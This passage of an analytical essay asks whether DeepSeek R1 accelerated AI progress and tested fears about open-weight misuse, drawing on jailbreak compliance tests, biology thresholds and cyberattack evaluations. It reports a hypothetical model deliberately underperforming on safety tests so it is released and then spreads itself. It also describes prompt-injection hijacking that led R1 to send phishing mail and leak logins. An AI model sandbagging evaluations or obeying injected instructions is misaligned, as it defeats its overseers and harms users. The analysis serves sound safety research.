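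| Developer | Model | Released (2025) | Index score | Practice before R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 28 April | 139.6 | published weights from 2023 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 12 July | 140.6 | kept its main models closed |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 5 August | 140.7 | no open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | 30 September | 141.3 | published weights from 2023 |

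Alibaba and Z.ai had released open models before R1 and continued to do so, so R1 does not explain the whole wave of Chinese open models. Alibaba also did not become consistently more open, since it released Qwen2.5-Max as a closed model days after R1.

Moonshot and OpenAI did change their release policies. Moonshot had announced Kimi k1.5 at about the same time as R1 without publishing its weights, but six months later it published the weights of K2. A plausible reason is that R1 had shown how much attention free weights could attract. OpenAI gave up little by releasing open models. The larger one only matched R1, Alibaba had published a better model in July, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-5 two days after its open models.

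Meta was also committed to open-weight models before R1. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that DeepSeek had strengthened his conviction that the world's open standard should be American. Meta released Llama 4 in April, and it scored 133.0, no better than V3.

R1 cannot have prompted some of the releases that followed it. Google released a new version of its reasoning model the day after R1, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model on 24 February. Developing such a model takes longer than that, so both companies must have started before R1 came out.

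### What the trend can reveal

If R1 sped up AI development as a whole, one might expect the best scores to rise faster after January 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tests for such a change by fitting two straight lines, which meet at a breakpoint, to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit puts the breakpoint at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave a 90% interval for the date of March 2023 to August 2024.

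R1 came out after that interval, so it cannot have caused this speed-up. METR's task-length measurements also show a faster pace starting in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models, which OpenAI had introduced before DeepSeek.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026, found that the record set by reasoning models had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. It is tempting to conclude that R1 had no effect. However, suppose that progress without R1 would have run at $b$ points a year, and that R1 added $\delta$ points a year from its release at time $t_{\text{R1}}$:

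$$S(t)=a+b\,t+\delta\,\max(0,\;t-t_{\text{R1}})$$

Finding $\delta$ requires a good estimate of $b$ from before R1. Of the 13 records on Epoch's line, only o1-mini and o1 are older than R1. The record rose at a rate of 23 points a year between those two models, and by about 13 points a year from o1 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Two models released three months apart are far too few to establish the earlier pace, so these figures don't establish that progress slowed after R1.

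A modest effect would also be hard to see. If R1 had sped up progress by 10%, from 12.7 points a year to the actual 14, the difference by June 2026 would be less than two points. Epoch's 90% range for a new record at that date is eight points wide. The straight line is therefore compatible with no effect, or with an effect spread through the whole period since January 2025.

Even perfect scores would not show what would have happened without R1. For example, the first gains from reinforcement learning might have been running out, and competition from DeepSeek might have persuaded companies to spend enough to keep up the pace. A researcher would need a comparison group of similar developers who never heard of R1, but none exists because everyone in the field read about it within days.

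*General capability* argues that the index's units are like IQ points, whose spacing depends on the statistical model, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. Epoch AI also warns that a real acceleration may be gradual instead of starting at a single date. Later data may make R1's effect even harder to isolate. According to the educational site Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which would be a much more obvious explanation than R1 for any later change in the trend.

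### Leaders and followers

Separating faster progress at the frontier from faster catching up behind it makes the dispute easier to resolve. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic made all 13 of the record-setting reasoning models. They were already developing reasoning models in January 2025 and did not need to learn the method from R1. They could still have saved money by copying DeepSeek's more efficient designs, but closed companies rarely disclose such details.

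This is what Seger and colleagues had expected of the leading developers. Developers trailing the leaders gained much more from R1: a strong teacher model, a training method that they knew would work, and evidence that publishing weights could make an unknown company famous. On the fourth expectation, there is good evidence that R1 sped up the trailing developers, but the evidence that it sped up the leaders is largely Altman's remark.

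Faster followers could still indirectly either speed up or slow down the leaders. A company that expects a rival to give away a similar model within months has a reason to develop its next model sooner. But it may also earn less from its current one, and so have less to spend on the next.

The leading developers were already planning very large investments. Altman joined President Trump on 21 January, the day after R1's release, to announce Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres. After Nvidia's shares fell, Morgan Stanley asked its industry contacts whether R1 was changing their plans to buy chips, and they consistently said it was not. If the largest companies were already building about as fast as they could, R1 could not have sped them up much.

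## Whether R1 was capable enough to test the fear of misuse

People who feared open-weight models expected users to remove the safety training and then use the models to do serious harm. R1 could confirm the first prediction even if it was a weak model, but it could test the second only if it could help someone do serious damage that they could not have done without it.

### How readily R1 complied

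On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release, researchers from Cisco, a maker of networking and security products, and the University of Pennsylvania published a safety test of R1. They took 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests covering cybercrime, misinformation and other illegal activities. They counted how many R1 and other models answered when someone tried to get around their refusals. R1 answered all 50. The table gives the full results, and Capacity, ITPro and Futurism also reported some of them.

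| Model | Open weights? | Share answered | Requests out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | yes | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o | no | 86% | 43 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 64% | 32 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | no | 26% | 13 |

With 50 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 93% to 100% for R1 and about 86% to 99% for Llama, so the test cannot distinguish the two. Both are clearly higher than o1-preview, whose interval is roughly 16% to 40%.

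Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and distillation, might have compromised R1's safety. Its own table makes this doubtful. Llama 3.1 did almost as badly without being a reasoning model, and o1-preview, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning, did best. A reader who commented under Cisco's post had a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety controls. (Cisco also sells software that filters what AI models take in and put out, and its post recommended that companies buy such protection.)

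CAISI, the American government's testing centre, reached a similar result in September 2025. According to NIST, the updated R1 of May 2025 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models CAISI tested, but it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so these numbers describe the model and not DeepSeek's app, which may have its own filters.

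CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. The updated R1 was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, it sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. This is a good reason not to let R1 handle a company's email, but it is a risk to R1's users, and the fear about open weights was mostly about harm that users would do to others.

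Amodei's remarks about biology in an interview with ChinaTalk, published on 5 February 2025, received a lot of attention. He described Anthropic's tests of whether a model will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because nothing stopped it from producing the information. He added that he did not think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, though they might be later that year or the next. Newspapers could make R1 seem like a biological threat by quoting the first remark without the second. Anthropic did not publish the test results, so outsiders can't check either remark.

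### Why refusals matter less for open weights

Suppose that a model is able to give useful help with a fraction $a$ of the harmful things people ask for, and that it refuses a fraction $r$ of the requests. The chance that a request gets useful help is

$$h = a\,(1-r)$$

A closed model's developer controls $r$. If a strong closed model has $a=0.5$ and refuses 92% of requests, then $h=0.04$. Now take a weaker open model with $a=0.1$ that refuses 6%, which gives $h=0.094$. If its developer had worked hard on safety and raised the refusal rate to 92%, $h$ would have fallen to 0.008, but only for people who left the model as they found it. Anyone who retrained it could bring $r$ back to about zero and $h$ back to 0.1. (The values of $a$ are invented.)

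Only $a$ matters for a determined person with the weights, and neither Cisco's test nor CAISI's refusal test measured it. A high refusal rate does protect against casual users, most of whom reached R1 through an app or a hosting company. It is also some evidence of how much care the developer took.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes its refusal results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because people who have the weights can remove refusals altogether. AISI found in July 2026 that the safeguards of recent open models hardly interfered with its hacking tests.

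The rates in the table may make even closed models look safer than they are. Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) argue in *Proprietary Problems* that a success rate for single requests is not enough to base safety decisions on, because models rank differently when the tester continues the conversation.

So the tests of R1 confirmed something that Kapoor and colleagues, who favoured openness, had already conceded in 2024. Llama 3.1, which had nearly the same score as R1, had been out for six months when R1 was released.

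### Dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of ability above which a developer or government thinks a model needs special safeguards. Anthropic's version is a series of AI Safety Levels. When Amodei spoke to ChinaTalk in February 2025, all of Anthropic's models were at level 2, which requires fairly ordinary security.

That changed in May 2025, when Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed level 3 safeguards. The concern was that the model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and Anthropic was mainly worried about biological ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, took this announcement as the starting point for *When is it important that open-weight models aren't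 released?* (2025).

Anthropic said only that it could not rule out the capability, which is weaker than saying the model has it, and it was applying its own definition to its own tests. The date is still useful, because this was the first time Anthropic had said this of one of its models, and it came four months after R1's release. In January, Anthropic was selling a model that beat R1 on METR's long tasks and that it had judged to be below the threshold.

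Greenblatt was more suspicious of other companies' models than the companies were. He noted that OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 all beat expert virologists on a test of practical virology knowledge, and that their developers had released them without special safeguards for biology. He thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was past the threshold, if testers drew out its full abilities. R1 had scored more than seven points below o3 on Epoch AI's general index, so his figure for o3 probably implies a much lower one for R1.

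Some doubt remains, because a general index doesn't test virology, and METR thought a little further training could have made R1 noticeably better at long tasks. A threshold for open weights should apply to the best version anyone can make from them, which is harder to measure than the version the developer published. Nobody seems to have run and published a serious biology test of a retrained R1. Still, on the available evidence, R1 was below the level at which its worried critics expected catastrophe, and Mowshowitz and Amodei both said so within weeks of its release.

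### The record of misuse

Hackers use DeepSeek's models. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (August 2026) reported that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI and using it to write advanced malicious software. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson.

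These reports are weak evidence about R1. By the summer of 2026 DeepSeek had published several better models, including V4, and hackers had no reason to keep using R1. The groups might also have carried out more attacks without AI, since AI is unlikely to be the only thing that changed. Hackers who work for the Chinese state are also the least likely to need published weights, since a Chinese company could have given them access to a private model. Open weights are more useful to criminals elsewhere, who can run a model on their own machines, where nobody can watch or ban them.

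There is no well-documented case of someone using R1 itself to cause harm on a large scale. How reassuring this is depends on the kind of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic could report in 2026 that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems because they keep records of what those models do, but nobody keeps such records for all the copies of R1. If people had used R1 in ten serious crimes, and investigators had a 5% chance of tracing each one to the model, the chance that the public would know of none of them would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody used R1 for fraud or ordinary hacking.

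A mass-casualty attack is different, because everybody would notice it and investigators would work hard to find out how the attackers did it. The absence of such an attack is therefore good evidence that R1 did not lead to one. But hardly anyone had expected a model as weak as R1 to do so, so this evidence does not help settle the disagreement about stronger models.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt estimated that publishing the weights of models that can actually help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a very large disaster, so in nearly all years the number of deaths would be close to zero.

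He gave two figures to support the estimate. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought that open models of this kind would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. Multiplying them gives

$$30{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 30{,}000$$

deaths a year, which is less than a third of his total. To reach 100,000 with pandemics the size of COVID-19, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year, and "somewhat more than 0.1%" is a stretched description of that. The rest could come from worse pandemics. A further 0.02% chance of one that kills 300 million people would add 60,000 deaths a year and bring the total to 90,000. Greenblatt did say that the harm is heavy-tailed, so he may have had something like this in mind. He also called the estimate quite uncertain, and a factor of three is small next to the uncertainty about how many people would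 try.

He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and he doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were as large. At 30,000 deaths, the cost would be $30 billion to $300 billion a year, and a supporter of open weights might find it easier to argue that the benefits outweigh it.

Greenblatt's figures compare a world with such open models to one where nobody publishes them and closed models have good safeguards. His estimate of 100,000 deaths is therefore the harm from developers failing to jointly withhold such models, and a company that publishes after an equally good model is already out adds far fewer deaths.

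Despite these numbers, Greenblatt concluded that people who are mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against open weights, because he thinks open models at this level probably reduce that larger risk. Safety researchers outside the companies could retrain them freely, study versions that never refuse and look at their internal workings. The public would also see more clearly what AI can do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 30% and expected takeover and other AI causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. On those figures, a year of open weights would prevent as many deaths as the 100,000 it causes if it lowered the larger risk by one part in 16,000.

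Greenblatt's conclusion depends on his estimate of 1.6 billion deaths, which is so large that almost any small reduction in takeover risk would outweigh the harm from misuse. Somebody who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity would need takeover risk to fall by one part in 80, which is much harder to believe. The same estimate would also weigh heavily against open weights if they raised takeover risk even slightly. Greenblatt acknowledged that they could do this by helping people outside the companies make AI more capable, which he thought was probably bad. The argument therefore depends on whether open weights raise or lower takeover risk overall, and he offered only his judgement on that.

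He did not recommend publishing such models either. He described it as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and thought a company that did so on its own authority would be acting aggressively towards everyone else. But he also thought campaigning against publication would use up political goodwill, since open weights are popular. Instead he wanted companies to keep their existing safety promises, test their models properly for biological risk, and leave virology out of the training data of open models. He also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers' orders.

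He expected to change his mind once models were more capable. He thought open weights would probably be bad once models could speed up AI research by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. He thought the same was probably true of models that could greatly speed up research into biological weapons, though he was less certain of this than he was about AI research.

### Objections to the estimate

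Some readers thought the estimate missed how rarely terrorists try to kill as many people as possible. One pointed out that the security writer Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for cheap and devastating terrorist plots, and that it produced plenty of ideas nobody has carried out. Alexander's figures in Astral Codex Ten support this view, since the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one.

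Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists and that this greatly reduces the risk. But he replied that it is hard to rule out a handful of slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to support probabilities as low as his. One publicized case might also inspire others, as happens with mass shootings. The median does little to answer this argument. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth starts a pandemic that kills 30 million, the median is zero and the average is 300,000. The median does support Alexander's hope that a small attack would come before a large one.

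Another reader thought that 0.1% was too low.

Another objection was that a dangerous model might deliberately do badly on its developer's safety tests, so that the company would release it believing it harmless, and the model would then spread by itself. Greenblatt's threshold would not protect against this, because it depends on the tests. R1 was nowhere near being able to deceive its developer in this way, and nobody claimed that it was.

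Another argument was that even if campaigning fails, some people should say in advance that publishing such models is a terrible idea, so that others will listen to them after something goes wrong.

### What safety researchers did with R1

The most damaging objection challenged the benefit Greenblatt was counting on. One commenter had looked for safety research that used the full weights of R1 or V3 and found very little. Researchers were instead using Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ and the 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The obvious reason is hardware, since DeepSeek's instructions for the full R1 assumed 16 expensive chips.

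If that is right, a developer could publish only its small models and keep the largest one closed. Outside researchers would lose little, and small models would become dangerous later than large ones. The commenter added that leaving virology out of the training data is cheaper for a small model than for a large one, because customers mostly want the large model and would not leave.

If DeepSeek had published the six distilled models without R1, safety research would have looked much the same. But other groups would have had to pay DeepSeek for access to R1 to produce their own collections of its reasoning, and several useful small models came from those collections.

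Greenblatt replied that people did use Llama models with 70 billion parameters, and that he expected large open models to become more valuable as the software for working with them improved. He also thought it quite possible that further open models would make no difference. AISI says in its study of hacking that its Model Transparency team needs access to weights for some of its work. This is better evidence that the benefit exists than of how large it is.

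Some questions can be studied only on capable models. For example, a small model may be too weak to recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Companies with closed models could meet part of this need by giving outside researchers deeper access, and Greenblatt said this would make open weights much less valuable.

R1 certainly drew public attention to AI, but most of what people took from it was about China and Nvidia's share price. The public awareness Greenblatt had in mind was an understanding of what AI can do and how it might go wrong.

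R1 was below the threshold, so the benefits and harms of releasing it are easy to weigh. Such a model causes very few deaths, if any, so even modest help to researchers justifies publishing it. Anthropic took the same view of such models in its July 2026 statement. The hard cases are models above the threshold, and R1's release provides no data about them.

### The open models that come closer

Open models have come closer in hacking than in any other area to a level that a developer thought too dangerous for the public. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for that reason in April 2026, and an open model that matched it would test the fear of misuse far better than R1 did.

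GLM-5.2, which AISI put 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, was not yet capable enough to test the fear of misuse. In the simulated attack on a company network, it kept up with Claude Opus 4.6 until about the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled. The networks had no defenders watching them, so a real company would probably have been harder to attack. AISI found that a full run on a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's models, which may make up for the difference. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, took AISI's results to mean that the gap between AI that companies can control and AI that nobody can control was shrinking.

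In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). TechInformed reports that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged about 76%. K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, which the best models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the exploits.

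Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published in August, is the most serious candidate so far for testing the fear of misuse. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, more than any other open model Irregular had tested. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate and slightly different test. Anthropic reported a much smaller gap, with GLM-5.3 producing working attacks on software flaws in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued that open models are becoming dangerous, so its figure calls for some caution. If it is roughly right, anybody could download a model close to Mythos about four months after Anthropic decided to restrict Mythos.

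Z.ai seems to have taken the danger seriously. It delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing and warned organizations beforehand about weaknesses in their systems. No disaster has occurred in four months, but that is a short time, and those warnings and the defenders who had early access to Mythos may have helped prevent one.

There is less evidence on biology. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which came out seven months after Claude Opus 4. So if Opus 4 was near the line, open models had probably reached it by mid-2026, unless their developers had removed the relevant knowledge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models and much more often than American ones, but did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI has gone further with closed models and found that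 the best outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab.

The world may therefore already be in the situation that Greenblatt described, and waiting will not reveal whether he was right. If open models add between 0.1 and 0.33 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic, the chance that they cause none in ten years is still between 97% and 99%. Careful trials of how much the models help inexperienced people with real laboratory work would give an answer much sooner.
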